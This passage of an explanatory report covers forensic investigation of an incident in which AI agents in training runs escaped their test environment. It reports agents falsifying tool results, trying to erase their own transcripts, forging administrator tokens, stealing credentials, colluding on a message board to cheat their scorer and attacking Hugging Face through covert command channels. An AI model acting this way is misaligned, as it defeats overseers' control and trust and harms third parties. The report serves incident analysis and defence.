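An average also doesn't show when the losses happened. The resets came in waves, one late on 9 July and two larger ones around midnight at the end of 10 July. The larger waves came after the agents found working Hugging Face credentials on the morning of 10 July and before they first managed to read files from a Hugging Face server early the next day. If the agents lost 4% of their activity overall, they may have lost a much larger share that night, which was one of the most important of the incident.

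#### Activity outside the dates

These estimates apply only to 7–13 July. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the package repository with a fresh one. They saw no message board activity from 26 June to 6 July and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were not missing any critical steps from that period.

### When silence in a log is evidence

The absence of a record is evidence against an event only if the event would probably have left one. If the wholesaler's mail company logs every outgoing email and the log shows none to a particular address, the agent almost certainly did not write to that address from the wholesaler's mailbox. The same log can't show whether the agent uploaded the customer list to a website.

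Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this precise:

`P(event | no record) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]`

Here p is the probability of the event before the investigator looked at the log, and d is the probability of finding a record if the event happened. The formula assumes that the log has no records of events that didn't happen, which is reasonable unless someone has falsified it.

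Take an API customer that suspected an intruder of creating an access key in December 2025. Suppose it put the probability at 10%, then looked in OpenAI's audit log and found no new key. If it believed that the log captured 99% of new keys, the probability would fall to about 0.1%:

`0.10 × 0.01 / (0.10 × 0.01 + 0.90) = 0.0011`

But if the log was dropping every record of a new key, d was zero and the probability was still 10%. The empty log looks the same in both cases, so the customer could not have worked out d from the log alone. The customer could have tested the log by creating a key and checking whether a record appeared.

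The value of d is the product of three probabilities: that the software writes the record, that the record survives, and that the investigator finds it. A short retention period or a careless search therefore lowers d even if the logging software is good. If the three probabilities are 99%, 90% and 80%, d is 71%, and the probability that the intruder created a key would fall from 10% to about 3%.

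The same reasoning applies to statements that investigators "found no evidence" of something. During the July incident, agents replaced a trusted software package in OpenAI's repository with one they controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job downloaded or ran the replacement. This is strong evidence that none did if the repository logged every download and the logs survived the agents' later break-in, but much weaker evidence if the logs were incomplete.

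Sometimes an event would destroy its own record. Several agents wanted to trigger a container reset because it would erase incriminating entries from their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that any of them had succeeded by 13 July, but acknowledge that a successful attempt might have erased the evidence. They are still fairly confident that none succeeded, because the agents discussed their attempts on the message board, and those discussions show a long series of failures. Resets did not affect the board, so the absence of a reported success there is better evidence than its absence from the transcripts.

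Finding no examples of a behaviour is also stronger evidence that it isn't common than that it isn't rare. In their early work, Wijk and colleagues often searched samples of 10 to 30 transcripts. If a behaviour is absent from 30 randomly chosen transcripts, it could still occur in almost 10% of the full set, at 95% confidence. For a sample of ten, the limit is about 26%. Both limits hold only if the search finds every example in the sample. Searching every transcript removes the sampling problem, but an imperfect search can still miss a behaviour that occurred only once or twice.

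Operators can make gaps in a log easier to interpret by having their software write a record at regular intervals, even when nothing is happening. If the record is due every minute and stops at 03:12, the investigator knows that logging failed at about that time and can't treat the gap as evidence that the agent was idle. In the same way, one of the July agents set up a program that posted regular messages to the board, so that when the messages stopped, the other agents would know when its container had reset.

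## Can running the system again fill the gaps?

Running the agent again can't recover a missing part of a transcript, but it can show how often the model acts in a certain way in a given situation, and sometimes which part of the input causes that behavior.

### Three kinds of replay

People use the word "replay" for three procedures, which support different conclusions:

| Procedure | What the investigator does | What it can show | What it can't show |
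|---|---|---|---|
| Playback | Goes through the recorded steps without using the model, and can repeat the commands on a clean copy of the machine | Whether the recorded commands produce the recorded results | Unrecorded steps; why the model chose an action |
| Re-run | Gives the model the recorded input again, usually many times | How often the model takes an action on that input | Whether it took the action on the original occasion |
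| Counterfactual re-run | Changes one input and keeps the rest | Whether that input affects how often the model takes the action | What happened on the original occasion |

Playback is the most reliable because it doesn't run the model. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used it to prepare tests in a simulated back office for an online shop. Before changing anything in a failed run, the software repeated the recorded actions from the beginning and checked that every result matched the original exactly. This works because the simulation is deterministic, meaning the same action in the same state always has the same result.

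Playback could also have exposed the false tool results in the July transcripts. If an investigator had run the recorded command in a clean container, it would have printed the expected word, not the one in the transcript. But a mismatch doesn't always mean tampering, because a command that prints the date or downloads a web page can give a different result each time.

### Why the same input can give a different output

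Forensic examiners normally expect a program to leave the same traces if they repeat the same actions. Gruber and Hilgert warn that this doesn't hold for agents. An examiner can still copy and hash a transcript repeatably, but the agent may behave differently when run again.

One reason is random sampling. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token. At higher temperatures, an operator can make the random choices repeatable by fixing the seed, the number from which the software generates them. However, *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) notes that some leading models may not accept a temperature setting.

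The arithmetic can also vary. Computers store each number with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. A busy server processes several customers' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The effect is usually too small to matter, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks higher. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, fixing the seed doesn't prevent this.

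Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). The lab gave a Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab switched to batch-invariant arithmetic, which adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

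In an agent, a single different token can change a tool call, and the result of that call can change everything that follows. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this on 80 tasks that required several tool calls, at temperature zero, with a fixed seed and one request at a time. The variation came from the server's cache, which stores calculations for the beginning of a text so that the server doesn't have to repeat them. Repeated runs matched in every token when cache reuse was switched off, but 37.4% of the tasks went differently with reuse than without it. The figure was 82.5% for a version of the same model that stores its numbers less precisely to save memory.

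With reuse switched on, two runs of this compressed version also differed from each other in 20.0% to 28.7% of tasks, because the server still held data from earlier conversations. Restoring the cache to its earlier state removed this variation. But an investigator could rarely do the same, because an agent's transcript doesn't contain the state of the server's cache.

Tools and web pages change too. The supplier's website may have new prices, or someone may have moved the customer list. An investigator can give the model the recorded results instead of letting it use the live tools, but this works only while it makes the same requests as the original agent. If it tries to open a file that the original agent never opened, there is no recorded result to give it.

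The model may also have changed. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article by the software vendor Morph, warns that developers update models and server settings without notice. Some developers return a `system_fingerprint` value with each response, meant to reveal such changes. If the operator stored this value, an investigator can compare it with the value from the re-runs.

Even a small chance of a difference at each step adds up over a long run. If a re-run has a 99% chance of matching the original at each step, the chance that it matches at all 50 steps is about 61% (0.99^50). Shah's software therefore reports how often the re-run chose the recorded action. An investigator can also test each step separately by giving the model the recorded history up to that point, so that an early difference doesn't affect the later tests.

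### What repeatable output costs

Developers can make their servers give repeatable output, but this slows the servers down. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual arithmetic and 42 seconds with an improved batch-invariant version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for its own version. That version can also repeat random choices if the operator supplies a seed.

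The slowdown can be greater on a shared server. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test with 11 simultaneous requests, only one of which needed repeatable output. The server had to use the slower arithmetic for all of them, and it produced 56% fewer tokens per second. *CoRun* (2026) reports reductions of up to 74% with batch-invariant arithmetic, and proposes a faster method that controls how the server groups requests and pads the batches.

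*LLM-42* suggests that this overhead may be why repeatable output is mostly limited to debugging and verification. The agent in an incident therefore probably ran on a server with repeatable mode off. If the investigator turns it on afterwards, the re-runs will agree with one another but may all differ from the original run.

### What 30 out of 100 runs would show

Suppose the wholesaler's transcript breaks off just after the agent opened the supplier's email. An investigator gives the model the same input 100 times, with simulated tools so that it can't send real messages. The agent sends the customer list in 30 of the runs.

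The re-runs show that the model could send the list after reading that email, but not that it did, because the original run could have been like the other 70. Without other evidence, we would conclude that the agent probably had not sent it. One reliable entry in the mail company's log would be better evidence than any number of re-runs.

A low count doesn't rule an action out either, especially when an operator runs many instances. If 10,000 instances each had a one-in-1,000 chance of doing something harmful, we would expect about ten to do it, but there would be a 90% chance that none of 100 re-runs did.

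Re-runs are more useful for comparing explanations of an action that other records have already established. Suppose the mail company's log shows that the agent sent the customer list, but the text of the supplier's email is lost. The wholesaler suspects that it contained a hidden line asking for the list, and the supplier says that it asked only for prices. The investigator writes both versions and runs the model 100 times on each. The agent sends the list in 30 runs with the hidden line and in three runs without it. The likelihood ratio is:

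`P(action | hidden line) / P(action | no hidden line) = 0.30 / 0.03 = 10`

The action is therefore ten times as likely if the email contained the hidden line. The probability that it did also depends on how likely each explanation was beforehand. If they were equally likely, the probability of a hidden line rises from 50% to 91%. If the other evidence made a plain request 20 times as likely as a hidden line, the probability of a hidden line rises from about 5% to only 33%.

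The ratio of 10 is also uncertain because it depends on only three runs without the hidden line. Its 95% interval is about 3 to 32. With 1,000 runs of each version and the same rates, the interval would narrow to about 7 to 14. More runs would not help if the investigator guessed the hidden line's wording incorrectly, or if the developer has changed the model since the incident.

### Changing one input

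If the email has survived, the investigator can re-run the system with only the hidden line removed. *AgentSentry* (2026), a proposed defence against prompt injection, also replaces the user's request with a fixed, neutral one. It re-runs the model with all four combinations of request (original or neutral) and tool result (original or cleaned), without carrying out the actions. If the wholesaler's agent still tried to send the customer list when the clerk's request was replaced, but not when the hidden line was removed, that would be good evidence that the email caused the action.

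*Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that search for information. The researchers delete one document from a list of ten search results, keep the earlier steps as recorded, and continue the run from there. They attribute any later difference entirely to the missing document. But unless the run would otherwise have repeated exactly, some of that difference may be due to chance.

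Canale and Soulis control for chance with what they call a paired placebo. They return the simulation to the point just before a suspected mistake, replace the agent's action and run the agent from there five times. They then do the same with the original action. If the agent succeeds in four of the five runs with the new action and one of the five with the original, they credit the new action with a gain of 60 percentage points, not 80.

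They also tested how stable the recorded outcomes were by restarting 143 runs five times each from an early point, with the original action unchanged. They dropped 40 of the runs, including 24 of the 65 recorded successes, because the outcome changed too often. An investigator has to work with the incident that occurred, even if its outcome changes when the run is restarted.

Comparisons between a re-run and the original also become harder to interpret at later steps, so it is easier to test what influenced the next action than what led to one 20 steps later. In a test of web-browsing agents, *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed an agent's chosen action from its list of options and ran the model again. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in both runs in only 28.1% of cases, and the two runs were often on quite different pages.

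Shah describes a related problem with finding the step that mattered. His method returns to a step, lets the model choose again, and counts how often the run still ends badly. But choosing again at an early, irrelevant step also changes all the later choices, so that step can appear important. He therefore looks for the last step at which a new choice still changes the outcome. The method found the right step in an artificial three-step example, but Shah did not test it on tools with real side effects.

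These methods compare how often an action occurs. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) addresses the stricter question of what a particular run would have done with a different instruction. Its method changes the instruction but reuses the random numbers from the original run, so new random draws can't explain any difference in the result. An investigator could do this only if the operator or developer had saved those numbers or could regenerate them.

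### When the model is no longer available

Any re-run requires the model's input and the model itself. Software such as OpenClaw doesn't store the full context window, so an investigator may have to guess part of the input. The developer may also have withdrawn the model.

In July, Wijk and colleagues could not query OpenAI's research model, which they estimate made up about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access" after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. GPT-5.6 Sol was still available, but it made up only about 5% of the agents, and its behaviour is weak evidence of what the research model would do.

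The investigators therefore had to rely on the transcripts to explain the agents' motives. With access to the model, they could have tested some of those explanations. For example, they could have told new instances that the scorer would check only the submitted answer, not the transcript, and counted how many still tried to falsify their tool results. Encryption implies that OpenAI kept a copy of the model, so this test may still be possible.

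Access to the model would not have been enough to repeat the whole incident. The agents were reacting to messages from hundreds of others, and the investigators had only incomplete transcripts and estimated message times. They could probably have tested single decisions, but a new run of 1,200 agents would soon have diverged from the original.

### Event journals

An operator can avoid some of this guesswork by keeping an event journal, a design known as event sourcing. The software adds an entry for every change to the agent's state, such as a new message or an edited memory, and never overwrites earlier entries. To find the state at a given moment, an investigator applies the changes in order from the beginning up to that point.

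For the agent that deleted a folder of photographs because of an outdated note, a journal would contain three entries:

1. Monday: add the note "This folder holds only duplicates".
2. Tuesday: delete the folder.
3. Wednesday: correct the note.

Applying only the first entry rebuilds the memory as it was just before the deletion, with the old note in place. The model doesn't have to run again, so its randomness doesn't matter.

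Akka's *How do you reconstruct what an agent knew when it decided?* says that this reconstruction is exact, whereas an investigator with ordinary logs has to infer the state. Akka sells software of this kind and offers no test results to support the claim. The principle holds, but only for changes that go through the journal. If the user had corrected the note in a separate text editor, the journal might have no entry for it. Akka's software can also mask personal data before writing an entry. The investigator then recovers the masked version, which may differ from the text the model received.

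The investigator can also rebuild the context window, but only if the journal stores either the assembled text or everything that went into it. In the second case, the investigator also needs the version of the software that assembled the text. If a tool returned a false result, the journal would still contain that false result. A complete copy of the model's input also doesn't explain why the model chose one action over another. For that, the investigator would still need re-runs and access to the same model.

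## How reliable are AI models as readers of the logs?

The July incident produced far more records than people could read. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words of English, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read them. Even if the transcripts averaged only a million tokens, one person would need 65,000 hours to read them all, or more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, so they gave most of the reading to AI models.

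The models could read the logs quickly, but it was hard to know how far to trust their results. OpenAI eventually let the investigators process up to 400 million tokens a minute, and at that rate 1,300 transcripts of a million tokens each would take just over three minutes.

### Right answers without evidence

A model can miss a record or misread it. It can also reach a true conclusion that the records it was given don't support, and an ordinary accuracy test would count that answer as correct. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to detect this error.

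Yun and colleagues used logs from AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that handle untrusted documents. Agents built on three models (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) had carried out tasks at a simulated bank. Before each tool call, the agent was supposed to write a short explanation and list the inputs it relied on, using identifiers such as `in-3`. The researchers selected 96 runs without regard to whether an attack had succeeded. They found a suitable action in 64 of these runs and chose one value from each action to investigate, such as the recipient's account number.

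Two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then read the records and answered three questions about each value:

- Did it appear in the user's request?
- Which records from before the action contained it?
- Which of those records did the agent cite?

The models could also answer that the evidence was insufficient. An ordinary program computed the correct answers from the complete logs, which the models did not have.

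#### One transfer, two sets of evidence

In one case, an agent opened a bill that listed an account number, then sent money to that account and cited `in-3`. One version of the evidence included the tool calls, their results and the agent's explanation, but didn't show which record `in-3` referred to. The other version added a table that linked `in-3` to the bill.

Sonnet answered both times that the agent had cited the bill:

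| Evidence | Answer the evidence supports | Sonnet's answer | Matches the complete log? | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the table | Can't tell | The bill | Yes | No |
| With the table | The bill | The bill | Yes | Yes |

Without the table, Sonnet made a good guess. The bill was the only earlier record with the account number, but the agent could have cited a different input that didn't contain it.

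An investigator can also cite the wrong record for a true finding. Suppose an investigator reports that the agent had read the account number before it sent the money, and cites the bank's confirmation of the transfer, which repeats the number. The finding is true, because the number was in the bill. But the confirmation would contain the same number if the agent had invented it, so it is no evidence of where the number came from. One answer in the experiment made a similar mistake when it listed the result of the action under investigation among the earlier sources.

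#### What the experiment found

In 28 of the 64 cases, the models needed the table to say which record the agent had cited. Their answers in those cases were as follows:

| Model and evidence | Supported answer | Correctly answered "can't tell" | Unsupported claim | Unsupported claims that matched the complete log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, without the table | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna, with the table | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
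| Sonnet, without the table | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet, with the table | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Luna's other two answers with the table were wrong in ways that didn't involve an unsupported claim.

In all 64 cases without the table, Sonnet correctly listed every earlier record that contained the value. Its mistake was then treating a likely source as the cited one.

An accuracy test would have missed most of the benefit of adding the table. Across all 64 cases, Sonnet's answers about citations matched the complete log in 46 cases without the table and 49 with it. The available evidence justified 26 of its answers without the table and 49 with it, counting correct answers of "can't tell". For Luna, matching answers rose from 43 to 49 and justified answers from 38 to 49. When Yun and colleagues weighted the 13 bank tasks equally, the share of justified answers rose by about 32 percentage points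 for Sonnet (95% interval 15 to 51) and 14 for Luna (0.3 to 30).

They also replaced identifiers such as `in-3` with random labels, since a number might encourage a model to guess. In the 28 cases that needed the table, Luna's unsupported claims fell from 21 to 14, but Sonnet's stayed at 26. Each model answered only once per version, so chance could explain part of any change.

The remedy is therefore to keep the table when exporting a log, but this doesn't make the models reliable. Even with the table and the original identifiers, each model got 15 of the 64 citation questions wrong. A simple program that searched for the value and looked up the identifiers got all 64 right, and it answered "can't tell" whenever it needed the table and the table was missing. An investigator should use such a program for any question that exact matching can settle.

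Accepting an answer because two models agree on it is not a safe substitute. Without the table, Luna and Sonnet gave the same unsupported answer in 11 cases where it happened to be true. The agent's own explanation also did not help the models find earlier records. When the researchers added it to the tool calls and results, Luna's score fell from 60 to 55 out of 64 and Sonnet's from 64 to 63, but these differences are too uncertain to show that the explanation did harm.

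The experiment covers a small number of tasks at one simulated bank. Both models had their reasoning switched off and might do better with it on. The researchers removed the table themselves, so the results don't show how often real logs lack one.

### Reconstructing a whole attack

Tracing one account number is much easier than reconstructing an attack. *DiagChain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) turns public logs of 23 attacks and parts of attacks into a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models) with 69 test scenarios. Each attack appears once with only the core evidence, once with some irrelevant activity added, and once with a broader selection of the original logs. A model searches the records and lists the attacker's steps in order, citing evidence for each.

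The best of the six models tested completed only 39.6% of the 849 steps. The measure is strict because, to complete a step, a model had to find the evidence, use it fully and put the step in the right order.

The models often found evidence but didn't cite it. GPT-5.5 saw 84.5% of the relevant evidence on average but cited only 61.9% in its steps. Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model, saw 72.0% and cited 34.1%. The larger models more often failed later, when putting the evidence in order.

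Giving a model more turns didn't reliably help. When Liu and colleagues raised GLM-5.2's limit from 15 turns to 25, it found more evidence, but its ordering became less stable. Checking the model's work helped more. In a test on 12 scenarios, GLM-5.2 was paired with software that kept a draft of the attack and checked each step for supporting records. With this software, the share of evidence that the model found but left out fell from 30.6% to 5.4%, and the accuracy of its ordering rose from 76.4% to 94.3%. However, the model became slightly worse at deciding which records belonged to the same step.

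These logs came from ordinary computer systems, not AI agents. They were also shorter than many of the July transcripts. GLM-5.2 used an average of about 93,000 tokens per scenario at the usual limit of 15 turns, far fewer than those transcripts contain.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on logs of coding agents, comparing their labels for 200 runs with the majority labels of three people. The models agreed strongly with the people on narrow checks, such as which files the agent had read. They struggled to judge whether the agent had followed its instructions, which is closer to what an incident investigator needs to know. This was harder because they had to track every action through a long log and work out the combined result.

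### How the July investigators used models

The main method in July was the classifier sweep, in which a model checks every transcript for the same behaviour. Researchers already use similar methods to find flaws in tests of AI models. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes two tools for this, Docent and Inspect Scout, and an earlier study in which a model flagged 23 instances of agents misusing test data.

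Wijk and colleagues ran twelve sweeps over the full set of transcripts. The subjects included attacks on Hugging Face, attempts to delete messages, deception of humans and attempts to warn them. Each sweep had two stages:

1. GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts in sections that fitted its context window. It listed the most relevant entries in each section, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5.
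2. An analysis agent, also built on GPT-5.6 Sol, read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others. It looked up parts of the transcripts where necessary and wrote a report.

The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 of API credits, or about $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits for free. The investigators also needed OpenAI to switch off the filters that normally restrict the model's work on cyberattacks, because the filters had initially interfered with the analysis.

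The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages of reports, which gave the investigators a second large body of text to read. The reports were often hard to understand and didn't always highlight the most important findings. For three of the twelve sweeps, the investigators had no time to make much use of the final analysis.

### Errors the investigators found

An analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another agent reported several nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Ordinary software could have caught the first error by comparing the number of records in the figure with the number in the source, and the second by comparing the two sets directly.

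Missed behaviour was harder to detect. An early sweep for deception did not pick up the falsified tool results. Wijk and colleagues discovered them during follow-up work, then ran a sweep specifically for tampering, which produced their figure of 96 transcripts. Even this sweep missed a case involving PHASEONE10841, the agent that started the main message board. The true total would be about 120 if the sweep caught 80% of the affected transcripts, and 192 if it caught half.

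The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent in the transcript. During the attack, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and gave it an innocent description. The analysis agent that wrote this up did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first account might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the change and, as far as the acting agent knew, the repository's owner might have approved it too.

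According to The Indian Express, Wijk said the main fault of the AI analysis was that it was "very credulous". The agents' private vocabulary also caused mistakes. For example, they called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen the answer to its task by a forbidden route and believed this would disqualify it. A reader who didn't know this usage might think someone had sabotaged the agent.

These weaknesses matter for two of the investigation's best-known findings. The estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack came from a classifier sweep. The conclusion about their motives relied partly on a separate analysis of 100 agents, which found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It classed the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels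 carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. The conclusion that most of the agents wanted information about the scorer is therefore safer than the exact split.

### When the analyst took part in the incident

GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, and instances of the same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it lied or deliberately misled them. They had seen it cooperate with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and they were concerned that reading the transcripts might make it more inclined to do so again. They did not notice any lies, but they aren't confident they would have.

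A model could also be biased without intending to deceive. If it has learned to reason the same way as the agent, it may accept the agent's excuses more readily than a person would. Yun and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem. In 17 of their 64 cases, the agent was built on Claude Haiku and one of the readers was Claude Sonnet. They did not measure whether this affected the answers.

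A further reason for caution in July was that the investigators used a model to read the transcripts, and the agents had falsified tool results to fool a model rather than a person.

A model from another company would have reduced the conflict of interest, although it might have been just as likely to take the transcripts at face value. Using one would probably have been difficult, since the investigators could study the transcripts only at OpenAI's offices and OpenAI treated some of the contents as trade secrets. A practical compromise would be to give both models the same random selection of passages and have people examine those where the models' answers differ.

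### Which checks catch which errors

Wijk and colleagues used several checks, each of which can catch different errors:

| Check | Example from July | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the original records | Tracing 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them | Large gaps in the data | Rare events; mistakes in the tracing |
| Reading by hand | Reading many messages and selected parts of transcripts | Misunderstood vocabulary; overly charitable summaries | Passages that nobody selected |
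| Second analysis agent | Reviewing the malicious code change | Careless mistakes by the first agent | Biases that both agents share |
| Replication by the developer | OpenAI repeating the tracing test with about 300 messages | Faults in the investigators' method; chance results from a small sample | Faults in data that both used; errors that favour the developer |

Analysis agents picked out most of the passages that the investigators read by hand, so this reading was only partly independent of the models. The other passages were chosen at random or suggested by OpenAI's researchers. A person who reads only what a model has selected can correct its interpretation but won't discover what it overlooked.

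To find missed falsifications, an investigator would need to read transcripts that the sweep did not flag. If a person read 100 of the roughly 1,200 unflagged transcripts from July and found no falsifications, up to about 35 could still contain them, at 95% confidence. If each transcript were a million tokens long, reading those 100 would take at least 5,000 hours, at 50 hours per million tokens.

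An easier test would be to insert known falsifications into copies of some transcripts and count how many the sweep finds. If it found 16 out of 20, its detection rate for falsifications of that kind would be about 80%. The result would not apply to tampering subtler than what the investigator inserted.

### The alternative to using models

Wijk and colleagues believe that a competent person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors and written more useful reports. They are less confident in their account of July than they would be for an incident simple enough to investigate by hand. But they say a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the available time without AI help.

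People reading a small random sample instead might have been able to show that many agents were cheating, but they probably couldn't have followed a discovery from one agent to the next, because the relevant messages were scattered across hundreds of transcripts. The analysis agents could search all the transcripts, as they did in the tracing test. A person can check each match by comparing the message with the tool call that wrote it, which is much quicker than finding the tool call.

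## Which agent, model or account carried out an action?

Once an investigator has matched a message to the tool call that wrote it, the transcript shows which instance was responsible. The victim of an attack starts with only an entry in its own log and the name of an account. To identify the organisation that ran the agent, an investigator must then link the action to an account, the account to an instance, the instance to a version of a model, and the model to an operator.

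In the wholesaler example, the storage company's log links the customer list to the clerk's account. The wholesaler's transcript shows the agent using the clerk's login at that moment, which links the account to an instance. The developer's records then link the request to a model version and to the customer who paid for it.

| Link | Record that can establish it | How the link can break |
|---|---|---|
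| Action to account | The affected service's log | Someone else uses the account with a stolen or borrowed credential |
| Account to instance | The operator's transcripts, or a separate credential for each instance | Many instances share an account, or a subagent uses its parent's |
| Instance to model version | The developer's records of the run | The log has the wrong model name, or none |
| Model to operator | The developer's customer records | The operator runs a downloaded model, so no developer has a record of the customer |

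### Shared and stolen accounts

A login credential identifies an account, but anyone who has the credential can use that account. Before the July incident, many of OpenAI's test agents shared a credential for the package repository by design. A repository log that recorded only the account name could not have shown which of these agents carried out an action.

The agents also created their own accounts. According to OpenAI, on 26 June an agent sent the repository a genuine token for renewing its access and a forged administrator token. The forged token's signature was invalid, but the repository replied with a new, validly signed administrator token. Another agent used the new token to create a permanent user. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

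Stolen credentials cause the opposite problem, because the log contains a real person's name. On 10 July, an agent posted stolen Hugging Face credentials to the message board. OpenAI counts 14 of them, all from a public dataset, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones. If an agent used one of these to upload a file, Hugging Face's log would have recorded the upload under the name of a user who knew nothing about it.

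A credential could also pass from one model to another. An instance of GPT-5.6 Sol took a Hugging Face server's credential from the message board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. Other agents had stolen the credential. A log that identified agents only by credential would have made the theft and the later use look like one agent's work.

On 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, instances of a different internal model found a signing key and forgery code that earlier agents had left in the repository. These instances were running in a separate test, and they used the key and code to make themselves administrators. An investigator who assumed that all uses of the key came from one attacker would have combined the actions of at least two models from two tests.

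SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends short-lived credentials, mainly to limit the damage from theft. They also help with attribution. If each instance has its own credential that expires when its task ends, a log entry with that credential points to one instance, unless the instance shared or lost it.

### Subagents

Separate credentials are less useful if the software doesn't record who delegated the work. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which runs an add-on that requests data from an outside service. The log records the second agent's request but not that another agent started the task. If the second agent had used the first one's credential, the service would have recorded only the first agent's name.

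In July, OpenAI intended most of its agents to work alone, but it says it let models delegate work to other agents in a fraction of its training and evaluation runs. An investigator therefore can't assume that only one model instance worked on each task.

The link between an action and a human user can fail in a similar way. When one agent serves several people and keeps shared notes, it may apply something from one person's session to another's, even if nobody attacks the system. The log would name the person in whose session the agent acted, although the relevant note came from someone else.

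Nian and colleagues suggest measuring the share of actions for which an investigator can recover the whole chain. If the wholesaler's agent took 50 actions and the records link 30 of them all the way back to a person, the share is 60%. The share can be low even when a log lists every action.

### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face could use the agents' sandbox logs to match their actions to individual commands and to their test submissions, according to the summary that Schneier quotes. The company used GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, to decode most of the material the agents had split up and encrypted.

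This was enough to establish how they got in. One malicious dataset pointed to files outside itself, so the server that processed it returned its own files, including passwords and access tokens. Another contained a template with code in it, which the server ran. Hugging Face could also follow the attack from day to day, as noze reports:

| Date | Reconstructed actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
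| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up remote control |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for targets |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's clusters and network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Reaching the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access and removing traces |

Hugging Face could not have rebuilt all of this from its server logs, which did not cover the sandbox. The logs also did little to identify the source, because the agents' route hid it at almost every step:

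- The accounts belonged to Hugging Face's users or to Hugging Face itself.
- Many requests came from the sandbox, and at least one came from the screenshot service.
- The agents did not connect directly to the machines they controlled. A script on those machines fetched new commands from a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds and uploaded the results to the same place. A network log would therefore have shown Hugging Face's machines communicating with Hugging Face's own website.
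- On 12 July an agent forged a token with Hugging Face's own signing material and used it in the sandbox to download a private file of 731 megabytes. That evening an agent downloaded the same file through OpenAI's package repository, so one theft could have looked like two.

Wijk and colleagues mention that on 10 July Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. This was a clue to the source, but OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so traffic from its network would not have looked suspicious by itself. An investigator who noticed the requests could not have told from the address whether an employee, an ordinary program or an escaped agent had sent them.

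The pattern of activity was more informative about the type of attacker. Hugging Face recognised from it that the attacker was an autonomous system, and thought the system resembled security research software. This does little to identify the model, since the same software can work with many models.

The companies connected the incidents only when they compared their findings on 20 July. OpenAI says the matching credentials made it possible that the incidents were the same. That caution was justified, because two attackers can steal or find the same credential. The matching network name and storage account made a coincidence much less likely.

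### How investigators matched messages to their authors

OpenAI's transcripts gave investigators a more direct way to identify who wrote a message. Each message was the name of a folder, so its text was in both the repository and the transcript of the agent that created it. Investigators could search the transcripts for the text, but they also had to check where it appeared. An agent was the author if the text was in a tool call that created the folder, and a reader if it was in the result of a command that listed the board's contents.

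The names in the messages were less reliable. Agents chose their own names, often based on their tasks. The agent PHASEONE10841 took its name from its target program and the number of the bug it had to exploit. A later agent with the same task also called itself PHASEONE, followed by a suffix. Three agents called 23619B, 23619E and 23619F apparently shared a task number. An investigator who shortened these names or treated them as task numbers would have mistaken several agents for one.

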